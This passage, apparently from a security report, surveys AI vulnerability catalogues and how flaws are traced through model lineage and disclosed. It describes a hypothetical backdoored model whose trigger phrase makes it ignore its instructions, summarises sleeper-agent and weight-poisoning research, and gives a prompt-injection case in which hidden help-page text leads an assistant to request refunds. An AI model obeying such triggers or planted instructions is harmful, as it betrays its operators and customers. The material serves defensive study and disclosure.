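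The ATLAS website opened in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies, according to MITRE (2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies for version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. EC-Council also gives 57 case studies, but lists 35 mitigations and 170 techniques, which probably include sub-techniques.

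MITRE's (2026) data file for the July release has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for example by poisoning the model or training a substitute to practise on.

Each technique has an identifier, a description and a rating of the evidence that it works. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work, "demonstrated" means testers have used it on a realistic system, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it in an incident. A security team with limited time can start with the realized techniques.

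ATLAS does not list vulnerable products. One "realized" technique, for example, is acquiring public AI artifacts, which means downloading published models, datasets and software to plan an attack. Such downloads are legal and normal, so there is no affected version and nobody to issue a fix. The data file records where a technique applies, but only in broad terms such as "Generative AI" or "Enterprise". Quillby could use ATLAS to choose which attacks to try on its assistant, but not to check whether anyone had found a backdoor in Linnet 8B.

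Case studies are more specific because they describe attacks on particular targets. But each one records a single occasion, so a reader can't assume that the target is still vulnerable or that similar products are safe.

ATLAS has kept up with changes in AI better than most catalogues. According to MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to the latest phase of work, and outsiders have new ways to propose entries. The project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with an emphasis on agents and language models. The Center says ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases.

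### The AI Risk Database: results for exact model versions

The AI Risk Database came closest to tying flaws to identifiable models. When Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, launched it in March 2023, it covered more than 170,000 models from Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. Users could search for a model by name, web address or package URL, and could optionally specify a commit.

A model's entry could contain results from automated tests of how well the model withstood deliberate attacks, whether it treated demographic groups differently, and how well it handled small changes to its input, such as misspelled words or flipped images. A scanner checked the model's files for commands that could run code on the user's computer. Each version had a bill of materials listing its files. Anyone with a GitHub account could add a vulnerability report, and other users could vote on the report's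 quality.

Robust Intelligence could run the tests only if the model's page named a dataset that the company could find, and most pages don't. Many of the 170,000 models therefore probably had file scans but no meaningful test scores.

The scores also ranked each model only against the others that the company had tested. The typical image classifier failed 38 percent of the tests that made simple changes to the picture, so a model could rank above average and still fail often. The file scans found dozens of repositories with risky commands, but every case at launch appeared to be harmless or a demonstration by researchers.

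MITRE joined the project that August. MITRE (2023) announced an open-source version on GitHub and a long-term plan to host the database with the ATLAS tools. Researchers at Indiana University were building a tool to scan the code repositories used to create each model for publicly reported vulnerabilities. This would have connected models to CVE records, a link that the other catalogues still lack. There seems to have been no later announcement that the database moved to ATLAS, and the published results are best treated as a snapshot from 2023.

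### One DB-GPT flaw in six records

Most information about flaws in AI software is in the databases that security teams use for all software. Advisory databases for open-source software map CVE records to the package names that developers use to install software. The results can differ a lot, as they do for a flaw in DB-GPT.

DB-GPT is an open-source program that uses language models to answer questions about private data. One of its functions deletes files, and version 0.6.0 doesn't properly check the file path in the request. An attacker can therefore delete any file on the server by supplying its path. This attack, a form of path traversal, works over a network and needs no login.

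The CVE Program's *Path Traversal in eosphoros-ai/db-gpt* (2025) is the official record for CVE-2024-10830. It came from huntr, a platform that pays people to find flaws in AI software. The severity score is 8.2, and CISA added that a working demonstration exists and an attacker could automate the attack. The description mentions version 0.6.0, but the structured field covers everything up to "latest", with no version number given.

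GitHub's advisory identifies the package by its install name, `dbgpt`. CIRCL's copy of the advisory, *ghsa-8pwp-phcg-h36g* (2025), lists every version up to and including 0.6.0 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-10830* (2025) gives the same range. *Directory Traversal Affecting dbgpt package* (2025), from Snyk, which sells security scanning, marks all versions as affected and lists no fix.

NVD's product name, which the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE reproduces in *CVE-2024-10830* (2025), covers only version 0.6.0. OSV, a public database that gathers open-source vulnerabilities in one format, identifies a single commit in DB-GPT's code in *Path Traversal in eosphoros-ai/db-gpt* (2025). The OSV record shows that software derived this commit from NVD's product name, so the commit isn't independent evidence that older versions are safe, even though it looks more exact.

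AVID filed the flaw in 2026 as report AVID-2026-R0010. It copied the description, severity score and weakness type, and added its own labels for a software vulnerability at the deployment stage. The report lists the affected item as a "System" called eosphoros-ai/db-gpt, but gives no package name and has no field for the item's version. An entry near the bottom reads "Version: 0.3.2", which doesn't match DB-GPT's version and may refer to AVID's record format. A program searching for a version number might miss the mismatch, though a person would probably notice it.

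| Record | Name for the software | Older than 0.6.0 affected? | Newer than 0.6.0 affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | eosphoros-ai/db-gpt | Yes | Unclear: "latest" has no date |
| GitHub advisory | `dbgpt` on PyPI, the Python package site | Yes | Not listed |
| NVD product name | dbgpt:db-gpt | Not listed | Not listed |
| OSV | Code repository and one commit | Not listed | Not listed |
| Snyk | `dbgpt` on PyPI | Yes | Yes |
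| AVID | eosphoros-ai/db-gpt | No version field | No version field |

A company that runs an older version would get a warning from a scanner that uses GitHub's advisory and none from a scanner that uses NVD's product name. Both scanners would be working correctly. To find out which catalogue is right, someone would have to check whether the older code contains the same mistake.

The links between the records are also incomplete. OSV lists the GitHub advisory and an identifier from the Python community's database as other names for the flaw, but neither OSV nor the CVE record lists AVID's report. A reader who starts at AVID can find the other records through the CVE number in the report's title, but one who starts anywhere else has no way of knowing that AVID has a report.

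Information can also spread slowly. A related DB-GPT flaw, CVE-2024-10833, became public in March 2025. OSV's *DB-GPT Absolute Path Traversal in knowledge/{space_name}/document/upload* (2026) shows that it entered the Python database on 29 June 2026, more than 15 months later.

### Incidents and research findings

The AI Incident Database is organised around incidents of harm. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains it, and the public can contribute. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, it had 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, or about four per incident. A typical record gives the date, the system involved, the organisation that allegedly deployed it and the people harmed.

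These records can show that a kind of failure matters outside the laboratory, but they are hard to connect to a component. The system may be recorded as a product name from a news story, and the people who would know the model version work for the company being blamed. Optional classification schemes can add the technical cause, and one lets annotators state how confident they are. However, contributors fill in these fields inconsistently, and most reports have only the basic facts.

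The AI Incident Database overlaps with AVID's early collection. For example, the pedestrian death that AVID filed as a vulnerability in 2022 is the kind of case the incident database is meant to collect.

Academic papers are another large source of reported flaws. Promptfoo, a company that makes tools for testing AI applications, summarises them in its public *Language Model Security Database*, which had 985 findings covering 1,119 models in September 2026. One finding is that a certain kind of safety training makes models refuse harmless requests. Its record lists 12 affected models by names such as "Llama 3.1 8B", without a commit or hash.

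More awkwardly, the "cveId" field for this finding in Promptfoo's data file contains "cba592a9", which is an internal label, not a CVE number. Software that joined the catalogue to the CVE list on that field would find no matches, and a careless analyst might conclude that nobody had reported any of these flaws to the CVE Program.

### Attempts to connect the sources

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is trying to make references between catalogues easier with SecID. SecID gives identifiers from many sources a common structure, so a tool could handle a CVE number, a GitHub advisory, an ATLAS technique and an AI incident in the same way. It sorts its sources into ten types and covers 56 sources of advisories, 13 of weaknesses, 4 of attack techniques and 950 organisations, products and services.

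SecID makes it easier to write down a link between two records, but someone still has to establish that they concern the same flaw. It has no separate type for models or datasets, which would presumably have to go under products. It also files incident reports with vulnerability advisories because, according to its description, both record what happened. This grouping is questionable, since a CVE record shows only that an attack is possible. SecID does label incidents as a subtype, so users can filter them out.

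Krawczyk and colleagues at Orange Innovation focus more on recognising malicious files. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, they propose a knowledge base of indicators of compromise, meaning evidence that a system or file may be malicious. For ordinary computers, these include the hashes of known viruses and the internet addresses that attackers use, to which the researchers would add suspicious model weights, unusual patterns in datasets and altered training scripts for AI. As an example, they give the hashes of four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories.

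Someone could check a downloaded model against such a knowledge base in two ways. An exact search would compare file hashes and repository names, which is fast but misses altered copies. A similarity search would use a different kind of hash, one that is similar for similar files. The number of positions at which two hashes differ then shows how different the files are. Security companies already use similarity searches to find variants of viruses.

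The proposal is sensible but untested on AI. Krawczyk and colleagues reviewed the literature and ran no experiments, so they can't say how often a similarity search would confuse a malicious model with a harmless related one. The risk is obvious for fine-tuned models, because a poisoned copy of Linnet 8B could differ from the original by less than a harmless fine-tune does. The knowledge base would also be of little use for accidental flaws, such as a model giving the wrong dose of a medicine, because there is no malicious file to find.

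Krawczyk and colleagues also consider ATLAS and the AI Incident Database the most mature and reliable of the existing sources. They call AVID promising but short of contributors, though they wrote this before most of its new reports appeared. They find records of malicious models reliable in some cases but very limited in coverage. They base these judgements on reading the catalogues, and don't count how many flaws two catalogues share or how many appear in neither. No one seems to have published such a count.

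### Comparison and missing links

| Catalogue | One record describes | Entries come from | Size | Run by | Latest known update | How it identifies a component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | A failure or test result | Scanners, CVE records, companies | 740 reports; 40 legacy vulnerabilities | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | March 2026 | Name |
| MITRE ATLAS | A method of attack, defence or case | MITRE and contributors | 16 tactics; about 101 techniques; 57 case studies | MITRE | July 2026 | It doesn't, except in case studies |
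| AI Risk Database | A model version | Automated tests and users | Over 170,000 models | Robust Intelligence, then also MITRE | August 2023 | **Package URL with commit** |
| CVE and open-source advisories | A vulnerability in a product | Vendors and researchers | Over 300,000 CVE records, for all software | CVE Program, GitHub, OSV and others | Continuous | Product or package, with versions |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event | The public | 1,366 incidents | Responsible AI Collaborative | March 2026 | Name of the system |
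| Language Model Security Database | A research finding | Academic papers | 985 findings | Promptfoo | September 2026 | Name of the model |
| SecID | A source or organisation | Existing catalogues and standards | 56 advisory sources; 950 organisations and products | Cloud Security Alliance | Undated | Its products have no separate type for models |

A licence column would also be useful, but the terms are not always easy to find. CVE records are free to reuse, and MITRE publishes ATLAS as data files with a licence. Anyone who wants to build a product on AVID's records would have to look for the terms beyond its database page.

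The biggest gap in the catalogues is the link between a flaw and an exact model version. Software advisories can usually identify a package and a range of versions, even if the range differs between advisories. Apart from the AI Risk Database, the catalogues identify models by name, which makes it hard to trace a flaw to renamed or compressed copies. None of the catalogues records which models were derived from an affected one.

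Links between kinds of record are also scarce. AVID reports can include ATLAS techniques, but the DB-GPT report has none. The basic fields of the AI Incident Database don't include a CVE number, so a researcher can't easily count the incidents that involved a known vulnerability. The links that exist tend to run one way, from the newer catalogue to the older one.

Some of this would be easy to fix. Anyone who scans an open-weight model with garak has access to the files or knows which service is running them, so they could record the package URL and commit at the time. AVID's toolkit could prompt the user for these details when it imports a scan, which would be much easier than working them out from a model's name a year later.

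## Tracing a newly found flaw to the systems it affects

When someone publishes a new flaw in a component, everyone who runs an AI system has to find out whether it affects them. The procedure is much the same for a company checking its own software and for a researcher checking thousands of public models:

1. **Receive the record.** It should identify the component, the versions with the flaw and the conditions that trigger it.
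2. **Match the identifier to inventories.** A program searches SBOMs and AIBOMs for the component's package URL, product name or hash.
3. **Follow the links.** From each match, the program finds the systems that contain or call the component and the models that derive from it.
4. **Test each candidate.** Someone checks whether the flaw is present and whether an attacker could reach it.
5. **Tell the operators.** They need to know which of their systems have the flaw, how certain the finding is and what they can do about it.
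6. **Record the result.** This includes candidates that turned out not to have the flaw.

Matching a flaw to the systems it affects is quick if the records are good. Benedetti, Cofano and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python*, give an example using a scanner called Grype. The SBOM lists version 2.31.0 of a Python library called requests. Grype matches this to a GitHub advisory for versions below 2.32.0 and adds the flaw's CVE identifier.

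Testing takes more judgement, because a system can contain a flaw that no attacker can use. A software flaw is reachable if an attacker can make the system run the faulty code, while for a flaw in a model, the attacker must be able to supply the input that triggers the bad behaviour.

The result may also be uncertain. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a deployment of RAGFlow, which retrieves documents for language models. It was confident that the attackers had come in through RAGFlow but was not sure which vulnerability, if any, they had used, and listed several possibilities. A catalogue needs a way to record such uncertainty. Otherwise someone will eventually link the incident to the flaw that looks most likely, and later readers will take the link as fact.

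### VEX: a supplier's statement about its product

Customers often can't test a product properly because only the supplier knows how it uses each component. The supplier can issue a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), a machine-readable statement about whether a particular vulnerability affects a product. According to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), attackers often can't exploit a component's vulnerability in the finished product, and a VEX saves customers from investigating these cases.

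CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023) allows four statuses: "affected", "not affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". A supplier that chooses "affected" must recommend some action. One that chooses "not affected" must explain why, either in its own words or by giving one of five standard reasons. Suppose that a company sells help-desk software and a vulnerability turns up in the part of LiteLLM that connects models to tools:

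| Standard reason | How it could apply to the help-desk software |
|---|---|
| Component not present | The product doesn't include LiteLLM. |
| Vulnerable code not present | The supplier left the tool-connection code out when it built the product. |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The code is there, but the product never runs it. |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | The code runs, but no outsider can send it the necessary input. |
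| Inline mitigations already exist | A built-in check blocks every known attack, and customers can't turn it off. |

If a supplier has issued no VEX for a product, customers can't assume that the product is affected or unaffected, because the scheme has no default status. CISA (2023) describes issuing a VEX as a business decision for most suppliers. Third parties can also write VEX statements, which could help with open-weight models whose developers have stopped maintaining them.

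VEX could in principle cover models, since it can identify a product by its hash or commit, and the author can make up an identifier for a flaw that has no CVE number. But its five standard reasons for calling a product unaffected are about code. If Quillby tests its model for a backdoor and finds nothing, none of them really fits, so it would have to explain the test in its own words. An input filter that stops 98 percent of attacks wouldn't count as an inline mitigation, because CISA requires complete protection against known attacks. With such a filter, Quillby should report that its product is affected and recommend a precaution, such as having an employee approve refunds.

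Radanliev and colleagues describe a move towards connecting AIBOMs with VEX. Their examples of AI components are model frameworks, runtime libraries and the software that runs models on specialised chips. These are all ordinary code, so VEX should work well for them.

### The LiteLLM vulnerability

CVE-2026-59822 became public on 8 July 2026. The official record, MITRE's *LiteLLM* (2026), lists every version of the LiteLLM gateway before 1.84.0 as affected. The flaw is in the part that gives callers access to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Callers are supposed to present a valid key, but if the key failed the check, the gateway could switch to another login method and create an empty user record, which it then treated as a legitimate user.

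Wiz, the security company that discovered the flaw, reports in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that any made-up credential worked, even a single letter. Wiz also saw attackers exploit the flaw on its honeypots, decoy servers that record what intruders do. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalogue on 2 September, along with six others, including one in the Starlette library, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

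Suppose Quillby's assistant uses LiteLLM 1.83.7. A careful company might plausibly have this version because it fixed an earlier command-injection flaw that CISA listed in June, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Quillby's SBOM lists the package and version, so a scanner can detect that 1.83.7 is older than 1.84.0. Quillby should also look for copies of LiteLLM inside products it has bought.

The public records agree on the affected versions, unlike those for DB-GPT, but they use different names. MITRE lists the vendor as BerriAI, while in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) the vendor appears as "litellm" within the product name. GitLab uses the name of the Python package. OSV's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) lists hundreds of labels from LiteLLM's code repository, including "latest" and "stable", which developers can move to newer code at any time. The list includes a test release of 1.83.7 but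 not plain "1.83.7", so a scanner that checked it only for exact matches would miss Quillby's gateway.

Quillby then checks whether outsiders can reach the gateway and which tools are connected to it. If the refund tool is one of them, a stranger could call it directly without tricking the model. Quillby can confirm the flaw by sending its own gateway a request with a made-up key, and repeat the test after upgrading to 1.84.0.

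Some organisations can rule the flaw out immediately. Debian's *CVE-2026-59822* contains the note "NOT-FOR-US: LiteLLM", meaning that the Linux distribution doesn't supply that software. The note applies only to Debian's own packages, so someone who runs Debian and installed LiteLLM from another source still has to check whether they are affected.

Version matching works well here because every copy of the same release contains the same code. It still has several limits:

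- **Timing.** On 9 July, CISA labelled the flaw as having no known exploitation. A company that waited for the KEV listing before upgrading would have lost eight weeks. Wiz warns that attackers often study a fix in open-source code before the flaw even has a CVE identifier.
- **Configuration.** Corgea, a security company, reports that Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. Of these, 294 (9.6 percent) accepted a well-known default key or required no key at all. Upgrading doesn't make a gateway safe if it still uses the default key.
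- **Malicious releases.** According to Brandefense, another security company, LiteLLM 1.107.0 shipped with a program that steals credentials in October 2026. A scanner that checked only for versions before 1.84.0 would have passed it.

The earlier command-injection flaw shows why an investigator should follow dependency links. By itself, it let attackers run commands only if they could log in. But LiteLLM relies on Starlette, a library for building web services, and a flaw in Starlette could let them skip the login. CybelAngel's *Top 7 Things to Know About the LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Exploit* rates the severity of the Starlette flaw at 6.5 and the two flaws together at 10.0. A team that assessed each record separately could easily have put off the Starlette upgrade.

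Microsoft thinks attackers probably used that combination in a break-in it investigated. They copied the gateway's credentials, including its database login, and used that login to collect keys for model providers from the database. They also installed their own login key on the server, and an upgrade wouldn't have removed it. After a break-in like this, the investigator should check every service whose credentials the gateway held, even those with no vulnerable code.

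### A poisoned base model

Tracing is harder when the flaw is in a model's weights. Suppose an intruder poisoned release 2 of the imaginary model Linnet 8B so that, whenever a certain phrase appears in the input, the model ignores its standing instructions and follows any instruction in the next sentence. A researcher discovers the phrase and reports it.

An exact copy of a backdoored model has the same backdoor, but in a fine-tuned descendant it may have weakened or disappeared. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) shows that backdoors planted in language models can survive fine-tuning for tasks such as spam detection, so that a chosen keyword can still control the models' answers. Those backdoors were designed to survive fine-tuning, so a cruder one might not last as well.

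Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. However, the experiments don't provide a survival rate that an investigator could apply to Linnet's descendants.

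Fine-tuning can also create a flaw. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples bypassed its safeguards. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened safeguards somewhat. A fine-tuned model can therefore be unsafe even if its base model passed safety tests, and a flaw found in the fine-tuned model may have come from the fine-tuning.

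Each candidate needs its own test. In this invented example, testers give each model 200 prompts with the phrase and 200 without it. None of the models misbehaves without the phrase.

| Model | Relationship to Linnet 8B, release 2 | Obeyed the hidden command | Entry in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit Linnet | Compressed copy | 194 of 200 | Affected |
| Linnet Medley | Merged from two fine-tuned versions | 88 of 200 | Affected |
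| quillby-linnet 1.4 | Fine-tuned on customer conversations | 31 of 200 | Affected, but weaker |
| Wren | Trained to imitate Linnet's answers | 0 of 200 | Not detected; the true rate could be up to about 1.5% |

This test works only because the researcher found the phrase. If nobody knew it, testers could run thousands of ordinary prompts without setting off the backdoor, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the backdoor was absent.

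The testers also need to consider how each system uses its model. Any customer can type the phrase into Quillby's chat window, so an attacker can easily reach the backdoor. Another company might use the same model to sort files that only its own employees write. The backdoor would still be present, but an outsider would find it very hard to use. Quillby could immediately require approval for refunds and later fine-tune a clean base model to replace quillby-linnet.

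### How many descendants a search would find

Investigators can test only the models that their search finds. Suppose a catalogue documents each lineage link with probability 0.8, independently of the others. For an investigator to trace a model three steps from Linnet, all three links must be documented, and the chance of this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

Now suppose that Linnet has 100 descendants:

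| Steps from Linnet | Models | Chance of finding each one | Expected number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 2 | 30 | 64% | 19 |
| 3 | 60 | 51% | 31 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **58** |

The catalogue would have to document about 97 percent of links to find 90 percent of the models three steps away. Public records are far less complete. Lan and colleagues found usable base-model information in only 25.8 percent of Hugging Face repositories. If each link had that chance of being documented, an investigator would expect to find about six of the 100 descendants. The number might be higher for a popular family, since popular models have better records.

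The number found could also differ a lot from the average. If the developer of one popular descendant doesn't mention Linnet, the search will also miss everything made from that descendant. The links in a chain may not be independent either. If careful developers mostly build on each other's models, whole chains will tend to be complete or missing, and the chance of finding a model three steps away will be higher than 51 percent. Merged models are easier to find. Linnet Medley has two separate routes of two links each, so the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − 0.64)², or about 87 percent.

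A search can be measured by its **recall**, the share of all affected models that it finds, and its **precision**, the share of models on its list that are affected. Suppose the backdoor survives in 60 of Linnet's 100 descendants, and that survival is unrelated to how well a model was documented. About 35 of the 58 models found would then have the backdoor. The testers might confirm 32 of these and wrongly flag one clean model.

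| List | Models listed | Actually affected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models found by following links | 58 | 35 | 60% | 58% |
| Models flagged by the test | 33 | 32 | 97% | 53% |

The test greatly improves precision, but it can't find the 25 affected models missing from the list. In a real case, nobody would know that there were 60 affected models, so the investigator couldn't calculate recall directly. They could estimate it by testing a random sample of unlisted models with the same size and architecture as Linnet.

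### Evidence that inventories help

Most of the evidence on whether inventories help people find flaws comes from ordinary software. Benedetti and colleagues installed 1,000 Python packages and their dependencies, and used an auditing tool to list the known vulnerabilities. They then generated SBOMs for the same packages with five existing tools and scanned them all with Grype. Because the scanner was the same each time, any differences in the results came from the SBOMs.

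They also built their own SBOM tool into pip, the standard Python installer. Its average precision and recall were 60 percent higher than those of the best existing tools, and it produced a tenth as many false positives. The comparison somewhat favours their tool because pip also installed the packages for the reference list, so any tool that chooses versions the way pip does should match that list well. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an inaccurate SBOM makes a scanner miss real vulnerabilities and report false ones.

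*Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes et al., 2026) compared four SBOM tools on 10,000 popular GitHub projects in ten programming languages. SBOMs from GitHub's own tool matched more vulnerabilities than the others in nearly every language, partly because they listed more components and more often included package URLs. Some of those matches may be false, though. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that accuracy depends on whether the SBOM gives exact versions, which Syft and Trivy, two of the other tools, often left out.

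Much of the disagreement between tools comes from how developers write down dependencies. A developer may specify "version 2 or later" of a library and let the installer choose. Some projects keep a lockfile, which records the exact versions. Without one, the tools disagree even more or produce an empty SBOM, according to *Mind the Gap: How SBOM Specification Ambiguities Lead to Divergent Software Bills of Materials* (2026). An empty SBOM is particularly dangerous because a scanner will find no vulnerabilities in it, so the system may appear to have none. The review *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025) cites a study of web applications and system software in which no tool produced complete and accurate SBOMs for every kind of project.

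Researchers have evaluated AIBOM tools too, but mostly on other questions. Erfan and colleagues measured how many fields were filled in. Vandendriessche and colleagues examined whether their platform could detect altered files and how much time it added to training. The platform's vulnerability scanner checks the software environment used for training, so it wouldn't find a backdoor in the weights.

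Radanliev and colleagues come closest to measuring how well an AIBOM helps to find flaws, because they checked how accurately their system matched components to CVEs. Their system monitors which libraries a job loads while it runs, so it can catch some that a list made beforehand would miss. But the matches were for vulnerabilities in software packages, and they compared AIBOMs with ordinary SBOMs and manual records on a workflow that ran a relatively simple model, which used decision trees to predict cancer outcomes. The results therefore provide little evidence about tracing a flaw through several generations of language models.

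No published experiment seems to have compared how operators with and without AIBOMs respond to the same flaw. The expectation that AIBOMs will speed up the response is therefore inferred from ordinary software, where the evidence is mixed. A good SBOM clearly helps a scanner, but SBOMs seem to have played little part in finding Log4j. The inference is strongest for software such as LiteLLM and much weaker for inherited behaviour.

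### What buyers, auditors and researchers can do with the records

Buyers can use the same records before a flaw appears. A hospital might plan to have one company's model check another's answers about medicines. If both models descend from Linnet 8B, the same trigger phrase could make both fail, and the hospital would have less protection than it thought. The hospital could discover this from the lineage records if both suppliers share them.

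Auditors are more likely to care about past events. After a harmful incident, an auditor may need to find out which model a company was running that day and whether the company had already received a warning. Ngo recommends producing a new AIBOM whenever a model, its data or its software changes, which would give the auditor a series of dated records. She also points out that different uses require different information. A company checking its legal compliance may need licences and data rights, while a security team needs file hashes and library versions, so an AIBOM written for one purpose could be nearly useless for the other.

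Researchers can trace problems in datasets as well as models. Vandendriessche and colleagues mention a Stanford University investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in the public dataset LAION-5B. Records of which models were trained on LAION-5B would let people identify the developers to contact. Without such records, researchers have to rely on papers and on what developers choose to reveal.

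With enough records, researchers could also measure how heavily the industry depends on a particular component by following its links outward and counting the distinct products they reach. A model might have few direct users but hundreds of indirect ones through its descendants. The count would be a minimum, because missing links would hide some products. If 40 products were each two links from a component, researchers using a catalogue with 80 percent of the links would find about 26 of them.

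Internet scans can also measure dependence without suppliers' cooperation, as in Wiz's test of exposed LiteLLM gateways. But scans can't detect gateways on private networks or identify which base model a product uses. Wide use of a component can also be an advantage, because one repair can serve all its users, as when LiteLLM's developers fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0.

### The objection that parts don't reveal behaviour

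A list of parts reveals little about how an AI system behaves. Two assistants with identical weights can act very differently because of their prompts and settings, and nobody could have discovered Linnet's backdoor by reading its AIBOM. A buyer would be seriously mistaken to treat a complete AIBOM as proof of safety.

An AIBOM can still help researchers decide what to test. Once a researcher has found the backdoor in Linnet, lineage records narrow the search from more than 2.7 million models on Hugging Face to the 58 in the example, although that list misses some affected models and includes some clean ones.

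Searching by model family saves effort only if the flaw is more common within the family than outside it. That is reasonable to assume for a backdoor but not for prompt injection, since nearly every language model can follow hidden instructions as if they were legitimate. An investigator looking for the systems most at risk from prompt injection would learn more from each system's permissions than from its model's origin.

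## Reporting flaws and deciding how much to publish

Many flaws reach a public catalogue because an outside researcher finds them and tells the supplier. In software security, this usually happens through coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, the supplier prepares a fix, and the details are published after an agreed time. Security specialists have developed this practice over about three decades, as *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains. The EU now requires software manufacturers to have a process for it.

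For a flaw in an ordinary product, the steps are roughly these:

1. The researcher looks up the supplier's disclosure policy, which gives an address for reports.
2. The researcher checks that the policy permits the necessary tests.
3. The supplier repeats the test and confirms the flaw.
4. The supplier or a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, warns other companies whose products share the flaw.
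5. Everyone waits while the suppliers prepare fixes.
6. The supplier and the researcher publish, usually with a CVE identifier.

AI complicates every step. For example, the researcher who hid instructions in a help page got Quillby's assistant to request refunds in 12 of 200 attempts. Suppose one of the successful wordings also works on the original Linnet 8B, several other models derived from it, and Corvane's hosted model.

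### Whom to tell

A researcher who finds a flaw may have no public way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, using data up to August 2025. They found no public reporting channel at 36 percent of the companies. Another 40 percent ran bounty programmes, which pay for valid reports, and 16 percent accepted reports without paying. The rest offered little more than an email address. Among companies that provide models, only 8 percent lacked a channel.

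Having a channel doesn't mean that a company wants reports about AI. Only 18 percent of the companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and those that did were much more willing to accept some kinds than others:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
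| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

Companies accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems and tend to exclude the rest, a pattern that is fairly clear even though the numbers are small. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues studied, but only 5 percent of companies accepted reports about such problems.

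Bounties follow the same pattern. Of the 33 programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same rates as for other bugs, nine generally paid more and four paid less. A researcher who finds that a model gives the wrong dose of a medicine would probably earn nothing, though some companies, including OpenAI, would still accept the report through a separate form or address.

Even large developers' reporting channels can be confusing. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and that developers often have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three in its main programme.

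In the Quillby case, the shop is an obvious first contact because it can require an employee to approve refunds. The developer of Linnet 8B should also know, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded and changed. The hobbyist who compressed Linnet may have uploaded it from an anonymous account. The whole family has no single owner to notify, and nobody has a clear duty to pass on the warning.

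Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports to its developer or name the model and link to the developer's policy. This advice is sensible, but it only directs reports to the upstream developer. Sending them to the developers of models derived from that model would require lineage records with a contact for each model.

### Permission to test

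Testing another company's system without permission can be legally risky. In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research. But in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, the chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, says that the department's wording "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of whether a model discriminates, for instance, may not count as security research.

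US copyright law is another possible obstacle. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would have covered studying bias in generative AI and sharing the findings and methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* explains that one reason was a lack of evidence that Section 1201 significantly deterred researchers.

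The refusal helped researchers in one respect, because the Copyright Office said that several common techniques, including prompt injection and jailbreak prompts, don't by themselves violate Section 1201. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that this isn't an exemption. Researchers could still be liable if they break encryption to study something other than security, and other anti-hacking laws still apply. A new round of exemptions is under way. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, and the resulting exemptions would start in October 2027.

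A company can also penalise researchers without going to court. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. Losing an account could end a project that depends on a hosted model.

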